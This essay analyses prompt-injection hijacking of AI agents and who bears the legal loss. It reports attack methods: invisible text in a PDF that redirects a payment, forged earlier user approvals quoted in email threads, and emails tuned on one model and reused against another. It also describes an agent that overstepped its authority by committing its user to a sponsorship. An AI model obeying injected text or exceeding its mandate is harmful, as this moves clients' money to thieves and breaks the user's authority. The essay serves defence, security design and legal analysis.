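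Every successful attack behind the 57 per cent figure was on a request answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 comes with a separate filter to stop people using it for hacking, and when that filter trips, the older model answers instead. This happened with about 64 per cent of requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking, but the filter may have diverted the most aggressive attacks, in which case that result overstates Fable 5.1's resistance. Either way, a safeguard against misuse left the product more exposed to hijacking, and no customer designed that arrangement.

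When Fable 5.1 was tested as a browser agent without safeguards, 2.6 per cent of prompt injection attempts succeeded. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none succeeded in 110 scenarios. But the testers had developed these attacks against an older model and did not adapt them to the safeguards, so the second result is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed against only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic.

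An AI agent can be hijacked without hidden text. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested an email assistant, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked only for something like a summary. An attacking model wrote emails meant to get the assistant to send an unauthorised reply. Ordinary deceptive emails worked less than 1 per cent of the time. When the attacker could revise its emails after seeing how the assistant responded, it succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios. Its most common method was to forge an earlier message, quoted further down the email thread, in which the user seemed to give permission.

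The attacker had an advantage here because it could read the assistant's standing instructions, which told the assistant not to ask the user before sending. It also only had to trigger an unwanted reply, which is much less serious than a $100,000 payment. Newer models may resist these attacks better. But the same emails fooled an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases, so an attacker can practise on one company's model and then attack another's.

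### How small chances add up

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 1 per cent after 10 attempts, 10 per cent after 100 and 63 per cent after 1,000. With the same *p*, the 1 per cent yearly risk assumed earlier for the law firm would correspond to about ten competent attempts a year.

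Independence means that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened in the others. Anthropic's figures allow a check of this because they include both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The table compares that number of scenarios with the formula's prediction for Fable 5.1. It includes an earlier, weaker version of Gray Swan's attacker and a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen.

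| Test (200 attempts per scenario) | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios hijacked, if independent | Scenarios actually hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, weaker attacker, no input filter | 9.26% | 40 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Coding, weaker attacker, input filter on | 2.05% | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, input filter on | 12.80% | 40 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Screen use, no input filter | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

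In the coding tests, the formula predicts too many hijacked scenarios, most obviously in the second row. Successful attacks cluster in some set-ups, while others resist all 200 attempts. VentureBeat reported the same pattern in an Anthropic system card from February 2026. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 98 per cent by about the twentieth.

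A deployer can therefore infer little about its own risk from an average success rate. The formula overstates the risk for a firm with a robust set-up and greatly understates it for a firm with a weak one. Attackers who learn from their failures also break the assumption, but in the other direction, because their later attempts are better than their first.

The assumption of independence matters even more across customers. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. Suppose a thousand law firms use the same agent and each receives an email with a 0.1 per cent chance of working. The expected number of thefts is one, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, one or two firms might lose money. If the agents all respond identically, one such email in a thousand works on every firm, at a total cost of $100 million, and the rest fail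 everywhere. Human bookkeepers also pay forgers, but a thousand of them don't all fall for the same letter at once. A single firm can't see this kind of risk building up, but a vendor with a thousand customers can at least look for it.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates other programs, which had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could keep usage statistics. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some output and named the billing file as the destination. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the bills.

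A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its own authority. Nobody broke into Hardy's system, and the compiler worked as its programmers had written it, but the system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file, not whether the person asking could. The law firm's bank likewise checked only that the agent had permission to pay, although the stranger whose words directed the payment had no such permission.

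*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a new form of this problem. It proposes that software check every use of a tool when the agent attempts it. The check would cover whose authority the agent is using, for which task, and where the text that prompted the action came from. An inbox complicates this check because the agent has permission to use it, but the hostile text also comes from it.

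Hardy's compiler was easy to fix, since the system could have used the customer's permissions for the customer's file. Language models are harder to fix because they don't reliably separate the user's request from a stranger's text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. It regards language models as inherently confusable deputies, and thinks that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be completely fixed. It advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, for instance by keeping powerful tools away from a model while it handles outsiders' text. A language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

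The NCSC's advice doesn't bind any court, and models have become more resistant to prompt injection since it was issued. But its conclusion doesn't depend on a particular attack success rate, and an English claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful organisation would have known.

### Training the model to resist

Only the model developer can train the model to resist hijacking, which it does by rewarding the model for treating instructions in documents and tool results as information. The benefits reach every customer at once and can be large. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 6.5 per cent for Fable 5 to 1 per cent for Fable 5.1.

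Training a model to resist injections can also make it worse at judging what its user wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with SecAlign, a version trained further for this purpose. Neither followed a set of 4,300 crude injections. But when the user asked for warnings about suspicious emails, the original flagged 89.8 per cent of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6 per cent. When emails falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply, the original wrongly replied 54 per cent of the time and SecAlign 88 per cent.

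The result suggests that a model can learn to resist the attacks it trained on while becoming more vulnerable to others. It comes from one training method on one older model, so it doesn't show that such training generally backfires. A vendor takes a risk if it relies on a developer's claim to have trained a model against injection without testing the model in its own product.

Vendors can't retrain most models, but they can choose which one to use. With no input filter, Gray Swan's stronger attacker succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 5 and 19 per cent against the less powerful Claude Sonnet 5. Part of the gap may come from Opus 5 passing some requests to an older model, as Fable 5.1 does, but the size of the gap matters more than its cause to a vendor choosing a model to read strangers' email.

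### Filtering what the agent reads

A filter is a separate program that scans incoming text and flags anything that looks like an injection. The model developer, the agent vendor or a security company can supply one, and a large deployer can add its own. Anthropic's filter was clearly worth having in the coding tests. In the screen-use test it made no difference to Fable 5.1, which failed only twice in 2,800 attempts even without it.

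A strict filter holds up genuine email, and a lenient one lets attacks through. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters on 8,400 emails in matched pairs. The emails in each pair were nearly identical, but one contained a clause falsely claiming that the assistant had authority to act. A useful filter should give that email a higher risk score. Across the whole set, a random email with the claim outscored a random one without it 43 per cent of the time for one filter and 59 per cent for the other. Guessing at random would give 50 per cent.

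Meta's filters look for the typical language of injections, and these emails contained none. But a better filter of the same kind would still have difficulty, because nothing in the emails shows whether the user gave permission.

The white text in the law firm's PDF should be easier to catch. Software can compare the words a program extracts from a document with the words a person would see on the page, and few legitimate closing statements contain invisible sentences. A thief who knew about that check could put the new account number in ordinary black type. The filter would then have to determine whether the client had really changed banks.

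Anthropic also uses a second filter, which examines what the agent is about to do and blocks dangerous actions. According to Anthropic's system card, an attack has to defeat both filters "independently to succeed". Assuming that their failures are statistically independent would be too optimistic. If each filter misses one attack in ten, the pair misses one in a hundred only if that assumption holds. Some attacks might look harmless to both filters, such as a polite request to pay a real client a sum the firm really owes.

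### Limiting what the agent can do

Training and filters make a hijacking less likely, while limits on the agent's powers reduce the damage if one happens. These limits work whatever the agent has read. The oldest is the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes limits on nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One of the agents previously ran with 12 secret access keys in a settings file. In the new design, a separate program holds the keys and makes approved requests for the agents, so a hijacked agent has no keys to leak. Each agent can contact only a short list of outside addresses and runs in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the system. The sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, too little to notice when the model takes between half a second and three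 seconds to respond. Reading files takes 20 to 40 per cent longer.

Those are small costs, though Maiti runs a technology firm and has an interest in showing that such designs work. The claim that the designs cover all eleven kinds of attack in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment comes from matching each attack to a control, which is weaker evidence than repeating the attacks. A list of approved addresses would not have protected the law firm, because its bank would have been on the list. A payment agent needs a limit on the payment, such as a list of approved accounts.

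Confirmation steps are another limit, but they take staff time and protect little if people approve without reading. Written rules take less effort, and any deployer can add one in a single sentence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave assistants email threads in which a colleague asked for two things, one that the user had authorised and one that involved writing to an outsider without permission. GPT-5.4 wrote to the outsider in 34 per cent of 100 scenarios, but never did so when the user's instructions included a sentence requiring sign-off for outside messages. With that sentence, the older GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65 to 12 per cent. The test involved no attacker, and a clever one might forge the sign-off, so such a rule is no substitute for a limit that software enforces.

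More ambitious designs keep untrusted text from steering the agent at all. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best known of these, CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents and extracts facts from them, but can't use tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a rule about that data.

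At the law firm, the plan might be to find each payment due today, look up the client's account on file and pay the money into it. The second model would read the PDF and might well output the thief's account number. But the plan would use only the account number on file, and a rule could also block payments to any account whose number came from an email, so the white text could not redirect the payment.

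CaMeL made agents moderately less useful on AgentDojo, completing 77 per cent of tasks compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the loss to grow as agents take on more open-ended work. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, a good assistant should act on it, but an agent that can't let an email influence its actions will ignore it. The law firm has the same difficulty with clients who really do change banks, but with only 40 payments a year it can hand the matter to a person. An agent whose whole job is responding to new information from outsiders can't easily do the same.

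The agent vendor controls most of these limits because it decides how the agent is built and which settings to offer customers. The deployer then chooses among those settings.

### How far the impossibility argument reaches

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. They draw on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that sharing information is appropriate only if it fits the norms of the setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. They apply the same questions to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false answer to one of these questions that would, if true, make the action appropriate. For example, the attacker might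 forge a message from the user. Even an agent that has the facts right may be persuaded by a bad argument about them, such as that an important client will leave unless the agent acts now.

The proof uses two situations that look identical to the agent after it has checked everything it can. In one, the client really has changed banks, and in the other, a thief is pretending to be the client. Since the agent has the same evidence in both, the probability *p* that it pays the new account is also the same.

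- If the email comes from the thief, the agent makes a mistake with probability *p*.
- If it comes from the client, the agent makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*.

The two error rates add up to 1 for any *p*, so at least one is a half or more. Making the agent more cautious lowers the error rate in one situation and raises it by the same amount in the other.

This is correct, but it applies only if two such situations exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say plainly that they haven't proved this for every deployment, and that a reliable way of checking removes the problem. The law firm has one. An employee can call the client on the number already on file, and the thief can't answer that phone. (Calling a number given in the email would be useless.)

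The proof also isn't specific to language models. It shows that an agent acting alone on claims it can't verify will not always avoid mistakes. The same is true of a human bookkeeper who receives a well-forged letter and has no phone to check it, but that doesn't mean firms can't protect client money.

The proof also doesn't cover the theft at the law firm, where the two situations were not identical, because an honest client doesn't send instructions in invisible text. The agent had evidence of fraud and paid anyway. That is a weakness in the model, and the proof gives no reason to think developers can't keep reducing it. The NCSC's pessimism is based on how language models process text, and it is more relevant to this theft than the proof is.

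The two errors also don't matter equally just because their rates add up to 1. On the figures assumed earlier, the firm has 40 changed accounts and an expected loss of $1,000 a year, so paying without checking costs it about $25 per change, while checking costs $5. Refusing every change would leave 40 clients waiting for their money. The impossibility argument is a good reason to build agents that can stop and ask, so it is a poor excuse for a vendor whose agent can't.

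### Finding the least-cost avoider

Liability has no effect on a thief nobody can find, so it is more useful to look for the least-cost avoider among the other parties, even though the thief could have prevented the loss at no cost.

Who is best placed to act depends on the precaution. Only the model developer can make the model more resistant, and it can spread the cost over all its customers. The vendor can most cheaply provide a pause for changed account details, because it builds the feature once, at $100 per firm per year on the earlier figures. A law firm that built its own would face the whole $500,000. The firm is best placed to phone the client, because it knows her and has her number. The employee can make that call if the agent pauses but can do almost nothing if it doesn't, and the client can do nothing in either case.

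This suggests that the vendor was best placed to prevent the theft at the law firm if its product had no pause, and that the firm was if it switched an existing pause off. The model developer is rarely best placed. Better training would have helped, but further gains in resistance are difficult and uncertain, while a pause is easy to add and works even against kinds of attack that don't exist yet. A developer that also sells the finished agent, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, is in a different position because it controls the pause too.

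Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the idea in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), proposing to place the loss on whichever party is best placed to weigh the precautions against the accidents and act on the result. The vendor knows how often attacks on its product succeed, while the firm knows how much money passes through its account. If the vendor keeps its attack figures secret, the firm can't do the weighing, and the case for placing the loss on the vendor gets stronger. Publishing the figures, as Anthropic does for its models, gives deployers a chance to choose well, although a three-person law firm probably wouldn't read a system card before buying software to pay its clients.

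The idea works less well when preventing a loss takes two precautions. A pause helps only if someone makes the phone call, which nobody will think to do without the pause. If the vendor bore the whole loss, the firm would have less reason to train its staff, and if the firm bore it all, the vendor would have less reason to build the feature.

### Two readings of a flaw nobody can repair

Many security experts think prompt injection has no complete fix, and OpenAI has come close to agreeing. People draw opposite conclusions from this about who is responsible.

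One view is that nobody behind the agent is at fault. If a builder trained its model carefully, filtered its inputs and published its results, blaming it for the attack that got through would mean blaming it for a problem that computer science hasn't solved. Using people instead isn't safe either, since forgers have long tricked bookkeepers into paying them.

The other conclusion is that whoever gives dangerous powers to a system with a known and permanent weakness is at fault for doing so. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Willison (2025) quotes, wrote in August 2025 that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks", and that most developers were pretending the problem wasn't there. His claim about developers is harder to sustain now that they publish their failure rates, but his claim about security remains true if "secure" means that no attack ever succeeds.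 On this view, whoever connected the model to a bank account is more at fault because they knew that they couldn't fix the weakness.

The law of dangerous animals is a helpful comparison. A zoo isn't careless for failing to train a tiger to be safe, but it is careless if it leaves the cage open. (England and most US states go further and make the keeper of a wild animal liable without any proof of carelessness. Whether agents deserve such a rule is a separate question, and an agent that drafts replies is not much of a tiger.)

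A pause and a phone call would have stopped the law firm's payment even if the model had followed every instruction in the white text. The argument that nobody is at fault therefore fails for the payment, though it is persuasive when applied to the model.

Whether it is reckless to release an agent that reads strangers' text depends on what the agent has the power to do. Syed and colleagues sort agents into four tiers by the consequences of failure, from looking up information to healthcare and critical infrastructure, and warn against relying on the lowest tier's safeguards in the higher ones. A hijacked scheduling assistant might book a bogus meeting, and it would be strange to call its maker reckless for accepting that risk. Even a payment agent that doesn't pause for human approval might be defensible if it handled only small sums that the bank could recall, or if it lost less money than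 the people it replaced.

Where the charge is justified, it applies to whoever chose the dangerous combination. Selling a general-purpose model is different from connecting it to a client account. If the vendor advertised an agent that reads email and makes payments unattended, the vendor mainly made the choice and the firm accepted it. The firm made the choice if it bought a tool for summarising email and connected it to the bank against the vendor's advice.

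## How a loss is divided when several parties are at fault

The agent vendor could have built a pause into its product, and the law firm could have phoned its client. A court might well find both careless. It would then have to decide how much of the $100,000 each should pay, and how to account for the thief, who deserves most of the blame but will pay nothing.

Most US states divide a loss by comparative fault, in which the jury assigns each party at fault a percentage of the responsibility. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from any one liable party. A party that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the others, which is called contribution. Under several liability, each party owes only its own percentage, and the victim bears any share that a liable party can't pay.

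England uses joint and several liability, and its courts divide the damages among the defendants according to what is just and equitable. Some US states have kept joint and several liability and others have abolished it. California has kept it for economic losses, such as stolen money, but not for pain and suffering.

### A percentage for the thief

A jury can compare two careless drivers because both did the same kind of thing badly, but a thief and a software company are much harder to compare. If the jury goes by intention, the thief should get nearly all the blame, but if it goes by who could easily have prevented the theft, the company should get a lot of it. Geoffrey Hazard, a former director of the American Law Institute, wrote that comparing negligence with intentional misconduct can be "impossible in theory".

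Courts have had to divide losses between careless and deliberate wrongdoers. In the New Jersey case *Blazovic v. Andrich*, an appeal court split the fault equally between a careless business and the group of men who had attacked one of its customers, because it decided that nobody could sensibly divide the injuries. The state's Supreme Court held in 1991 that a jury should instead weigh the actual fault on each side, which is fairer but gives the jury no method for doing so.

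The percentage of fault assigned to the thief matters most where each party pays only its own share. Under that rule, the party that failed to prevent the crime pays less the worse the crime is. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have objected to letting careless defendants reduce their liability in this way.

The American Law Institute's solution is section 14 of *Torts: Apportionment of Liability*, its restatement of the law on dividing liability. Under section 14, a party that is liable for failing to protect someone from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" (a deliberate civil wrong, such as an assault or a theft) owes the wrongdoer's share of the damages as well as its own. A security company whose guard went home early therefore can't reduce what it owes by arguing that the burglar was more to blame.

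Section 14 fits the law firm, which had to keep its client's money safe, and a vendor that left out a pause meant mainly to stop fraud. It fits the model developer less well, because a general-purpose model isn't a safeguard against any particular theft.

Indiana rejected the rule in section 14. The estate of a man killed at a motel wanted the owner to pay the killer's share of the damages too, and the state's Court of Appeals adopted section 14 in 2012. *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2013) reproduces the state Supreme Court's reasons for refusing to do so. The legislature had told juries to count intentional wrongs when dividing fault, and had abolished joint and several liability in these suits. It had also left defendants no right of contribution, so the owner would have had no way to recover the killer's share after paying it.

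Those reasons depend mostly on one state's statute, but section 14 can be harsh under any statute. A company that was 2 per cent at fault might owe nearly all of a loss that a criminal planned. Indiana softens its rule by letting a jury assign a careless owner a larger share than the attacker, for instance if the crime could not have happened without the owner's lapse.

### Dividing the $100,000

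In this hypothetical example, a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 25 per cent on the agent vendor and 15 per cent on the law firm. The example assumes that the law allows every claim, though the usual bar on suing for purely financial loss might defeat the client's claim against the vendor.

| Rule | Client can recover | Vendor owes the client | Firm owes the client |
|---|---|---|---|
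| Each pays only its own share | $40,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| The court reallocates the missing share in proportion | $100,000 | $62,500 | $37,500 |
| Section 14 | $100,000 | Up to $85,000 | Up to $75,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 |

In the second row, the parties who can pay hold 40 percentage points of the fault. The vendor holds 25 of those points, so it pays 25/40 of the loss, or $62,500, and the firm pays the remaining $37,500. In the last two rows, the client can choose whom to pursue but can't collect more than $100,000 in total. If the vendor and the firm then split that amount in proportion to fault, each would pay the same as in the second row.

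The results differ more if the vendor goes bankrupt. The firm would owe $15,000 under the first rule, $75,000 under section 14 and the full $100,000 under the other two.

The two rules also differ in how much the thief's percentage matters. If the jury instead gave the thief 95 per cent, the vendor 3 and the firm 2, the client would recover only $5,000 under the first rule. Under the second, the vendor would pay $60,000 and the firm $40,000, almost the same as before. Reallocation therefore mostly avoids Hazard's problem, because what each company pays depends only on its fault relative to the other's.

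US states also differ on whether a jury can assign a share to an unidentified person. Where it can't, the jury has to divide the whole loss between the vendor and the firm from the start.

### Payments diverted by hacked email

No reported decision divides the loss from a hijacked payment agent. The nearest precedents are US cases in which a criminal got into a business's email, or imitated it, and sent a customer false payment instructions.

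In the Sixth Circuit's *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one car dealer agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from another for about $736,225. A hacker inside the seller's email account asked the buyer to send the money to a bank in Texas and hid the buyer's replies. The buyer paid and collected the cars. A trial judge thought both dealers had been negligent but ordered the buyer to pay again, simply because the seller had never received the money.

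The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision. It ordered a trial on which dealer had been in the best position to prevent the fraud and how much responsibility each bore. The parties eventually settled, according to the law firm Troutman, so the case produced no final ruling on how to divide the loss.

In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), which the Sixth Circuit relied on, Arrow wired $570,000 for 12 trucks to hackers who had broken into both companies' email. The federal judge in Florida found that neither company had been careless with its email, but ruled that Arrow must bear the whole loss because it had received two conflicting sets of bank details and had not checked with the seller before paying.

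The payer has usually lost since then, too. The Sixth Circuit's *Schultz Excavating & Asphalt v. Smyrna Ready Mix Concrete, LLC* (2025) upheld a ruling that made Smyrna bear all of a $267,658.50 loss, though nobody could establish whose email the fraudster had hacked. Smyrna had posted two cheques to a new payee in a new state without calling Schultz. (Schultz's bookkeeper had received a similar request two months before Smyrna did, found it suspicious and phoned.)

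A California restaurant settled an injury claim for $475,000, lost the money to an impostor, and still had to pay the claimant. Bloomberg Law's *Defendant Duped by Fraudster in Settlement Must Still Pay Sum* (2025) describes the decision as the first such ruling by the state's appeal courts. Proskauer's *Thomas v. Corbyn Restaurant Dev. Corp.* (2025) explains that the trial judge found no California authority and borrowed the "best position" test from federal cases.

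That test isn't settled law everywhere. In April 2026 the Ohio Court of Appeals held in *Yangtze RR Fasteners Internatl. USA, Inc. v. Ohio Valley Trackwork, Inc.* that a buyer should have phoned before wiring money to a stranger's account in New Mexico, but it left open whether Ohio should adopt the test. Vinson & Elkins' *Who's to Blame?* finds no clear consensus in Texas either.

In *Bile v. RREMC* (2016), a federal judge put the loss of a $63,000 settlement on the claimant who was owed it. The claimant's lawyer had discovered an attempt to divert the money to an account in London but didn't warn the other side, which paid that account two days later. An agent vendor that learned of attacks on its product and told none of its customers would be in much the same position as that lawyer.

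These cases count against the law firm because the PDF gave new bank details, the same warning sign that Arrow missed, and nobody phoned the client to check them.

These cases offer much less guidance about the vendor. In each one, a person saw the new payment details and could have called to confirm them. Nobody at the law firm saw them, because the agent paid without showing them to anyone. The vendor's design therefore bears on who could best have prevented the loss. None of these courts had to consider this argument, because no software company was a party. The hacker in *Beau Townsend* had abused the settings of an outside email service, but only the two dealers were in court.

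The judges also gave the hackers no percentage. In most of these cases they put the whole loss on one business, though in *Beau Townsend* the court considered dividing it between the two. In practice, this has the same effect as reallocating the hackers' share to the businesses.

### Proving whose fault it was

In *Schultz*, the trial judge agreed that Schultz's email habits were poor, since it used a Yahoo account and shared passwords. Smyrna still lost because it couldn't prove that those habits had given the fraudster access. A law firm suing the vendor of its AI agent could lose for the same reason if the vendor held all the records.

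Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would make this kind of gap expensive for whoever should have kept the records. It would require four things of an agent's design:

- Before a high-risk action, the agent describes what it is about to do and gets a person's confirmation.
- When it gives advice that people may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
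- The developer or deployer that controls the logging keeps records that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

The main evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool use, approvals and changes to the system. A court would use it to find the step where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. If the log was missing or suspiciously thin, the court could assume that the missing records would have hurt the party that controlled them (an adverse inference), or require that party to prove it was not at fault.

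None of Yao's four worked cases involves a hijacker. In one, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and it committed him to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship while he slept. Yao treats this as an unauthorised step towards the user's goal, so liability depends largely on who left the agent free to take that step and how much freedom the user knowingly gave it. If an agent instead adopts a new goal that nobody approved, Yao would free the user from liability for its conduct and make the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

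The law firm's payment fits both descriptions. It was a step in making the day's payments, which the employee had asked for, and it served a thief's goal, which nobody at the firm had approved. The choice of description may not matter much here, because either way the agent lacked a confirmation step before an expensive and irreversible act. It matters more if hidden text makes an agent email a client list to a stranger. Treating that as a new goal would make the developer strictly liable for an outsider's crime, however good its defences. Yao's argument for strict liability concerns agents that deviate from their task without outside interference, and it doesn't obviously extend to agents hijacked by an outsider.

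The standard could also increase the firm's share. Yao accepts that users who knowingly put an agent into an autonomous mode may bear more of the fault if their choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk. Turning on a setting labelled "pay new accounts without asking" would count heavily against the firm, much more than turning on a general setting labelled "autonomous".

To show a hijacking, the log would have to include the text exactly as the software extracted it from the PDF, including any white text. It should also record where that text came from, which account was on file and who had chosen the settings. A log of only the agent's actions would contain no trace of a thief. If the vendor had designed the log that way, the inference should go against the vendor, and if the firm had deleted the PDF, it should go against the firm. The inference only decides who bears the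 loss while it remains uncertain whether there was a thief.

Someone also has to store the log where the agent can't delete it, since a hijacker could order the agent to do so, as the impostor in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment did with an agent's memory files. Complete logs also increase the risk of data theft. A law firm's log, for example, would hold a second copy of its clients' confidential letters.

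*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine three observable features of an AI system as proxies: its pursuit of goals for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety design for a standard of care. A causal graph then connects the system to its developers, the companies that fine-tuned it, its deployers and its users, so that a court can trace blame back to people. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale.

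A diagram of a hijacking needs an extra node for the attacker. At the law firm, arrows would run from the thief through the PDF and the agent to the bank. Other arrows would reach the agent from the developer that trained the model, the vendor whose payment tool had no built-in pause, the firm that connected the client account and the employee who set the task. A court could remove each contribution in turn and ask whether the thief would still have got the money. But removing almost any of them, including the employee's innocent request, would have stopped the theft that day.

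The three features help to separate the contributions, though not equally well. Safety design is the most useful, because it draws attention to the missing pause. Goal pursuit could mislead a court badly, because the goal behind the new account number was the thief's. The graph therefore has to show where each goal entered. Even then, it wouldn't show each party's percentage of the fault, so the jury would still have to decide whether the vendor's share should be 25 per cent or some other figure.

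### How contracts and insurance move the loss

A jury's percentages may have little effect on who finally pays. Suppose the vendor's terms limit its liability to one year's fees, which are $5,000 for this firm. The client collects her $100,000 from the firm, which then seeks the vendor's $62,500 share but recovers only $5,000. The firm therefore bears 95 per cent of the loss, even though the jury found the vendor more at fault.

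US courts usually enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses, with exceptions for some serious misconduct. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms. Agent builders have a motive to include a cap while the law is unclear. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, September 2026).

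The firm might next turn to its insurer. *Sixth Circuit Finds Insurer Obligated to Cover Loss from Fraudulent Email Scheme* describes a 2018 case under Michigan law, *American Tooling v. Travelers*, that would help the firm. A manufacturer wired money to an impostor posing as one of its suppliers, and the court held that the computer-fraud section of its crime policy covered the loss. A theft through a payment agent looks at least as much like computer fraud, since no employee's decision came between the false message and the transfer. But courts have read similar policies differently, and the firm's policy would also have to cover money it held for clients.

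Insurers are increasingly excluding AI from general liability and professional liability policies, and most of the businesses affected haven't checked, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem because her new company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, but other trade reports describe the same trend.

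In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, so an insurer could argue that any theft carried out through an AI agent arises out of AI. The law firm would answer that the theft arose out of ordinary fraud. Its best argument for being paid would be that a human criminal planned everything, which also supports its moral case.

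Insurance policies that don't mention AI, including cyber policies, could leave claims in dispute, Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. AI agents have also unsettled the definition of a hack that insurers spent years developing, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). A cyber policy that pays only when somebody breaks into a system might not cover a loss caused by an attacker who just sent an email.

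Insurers have good reason to be cautious. Insurance works best when only a few customers claim each year and the rest cover their losses, but firms that use the same AI agent could all claim at once.

### Strict liability and the unmade phone call

Some scholars would rely less on dividing fault and more on strict liability, under which the vendor would pay for a hijacking however careful it had been. Compulsory insurance would ensure that the vendor could pay. The client would not have to prove what went wrong inside a product she had never seen. Yao cites the law professor David Vladeck, who argued that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate losses from highly autonomous machines. Yao prefers fault-based liability but accepts that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would work better where the party at fault can't pay.

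Strict liability also has political appeal. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits, not new rules, to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing US law covers rogue agents. A clear rule of strict liability would remove much of that doubt. It would also spread the cost of thefts across firms. On the figures assumed earlier, a vendor without a pause would charge each firm about $1,000 more a year to cover thefts, which most firms could afford much more easily than a sudden loss of $100,000.

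The main objection is that deployers would take less care if the vendor or an insurer paid for every theft. The firm's checks on changed accounts cost it $300 a year and, together with the vendor's pause, cut the yearly chance of a theft from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the firm bears none of the losses, only others benefit from that $300. Insuring the firm instead of the vendor creates the same problem, which economists call moral hazard.

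A partial answer is to leave the firm with some of the loss. The checks reduce the chance of a theft by 0.9 percentage points, so they pay for themselves only if the firm's own share of each theft is more than $300 ÷ 0.009, or about $33,000. An ordinary deductible of a few thousand dollars would be far too small. So would the firm's $15,000 under the rule that each party pays only its own share. The $37,500 it would owe after reallocation is just enough, and the vendor's $62,500 easily justifies spending $100 per firm on the pause. (This leaves out the firm's reputation and its professional duties, which would make most lawyers pick up the phone anyway.)

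Insurers could also reward care directly. Yao suggests using interaction logs to set premiums, with discounts for agents that have proper safeguards, and notes that the insurer HSB announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. An insurer could even refuse to pay if nobody had phoned the client about her new account. That would give the firm a strong reason to call, but a small firm that didn't call could be left with a $100,000 debt and no cover after a theft, so the client might still not get her money.
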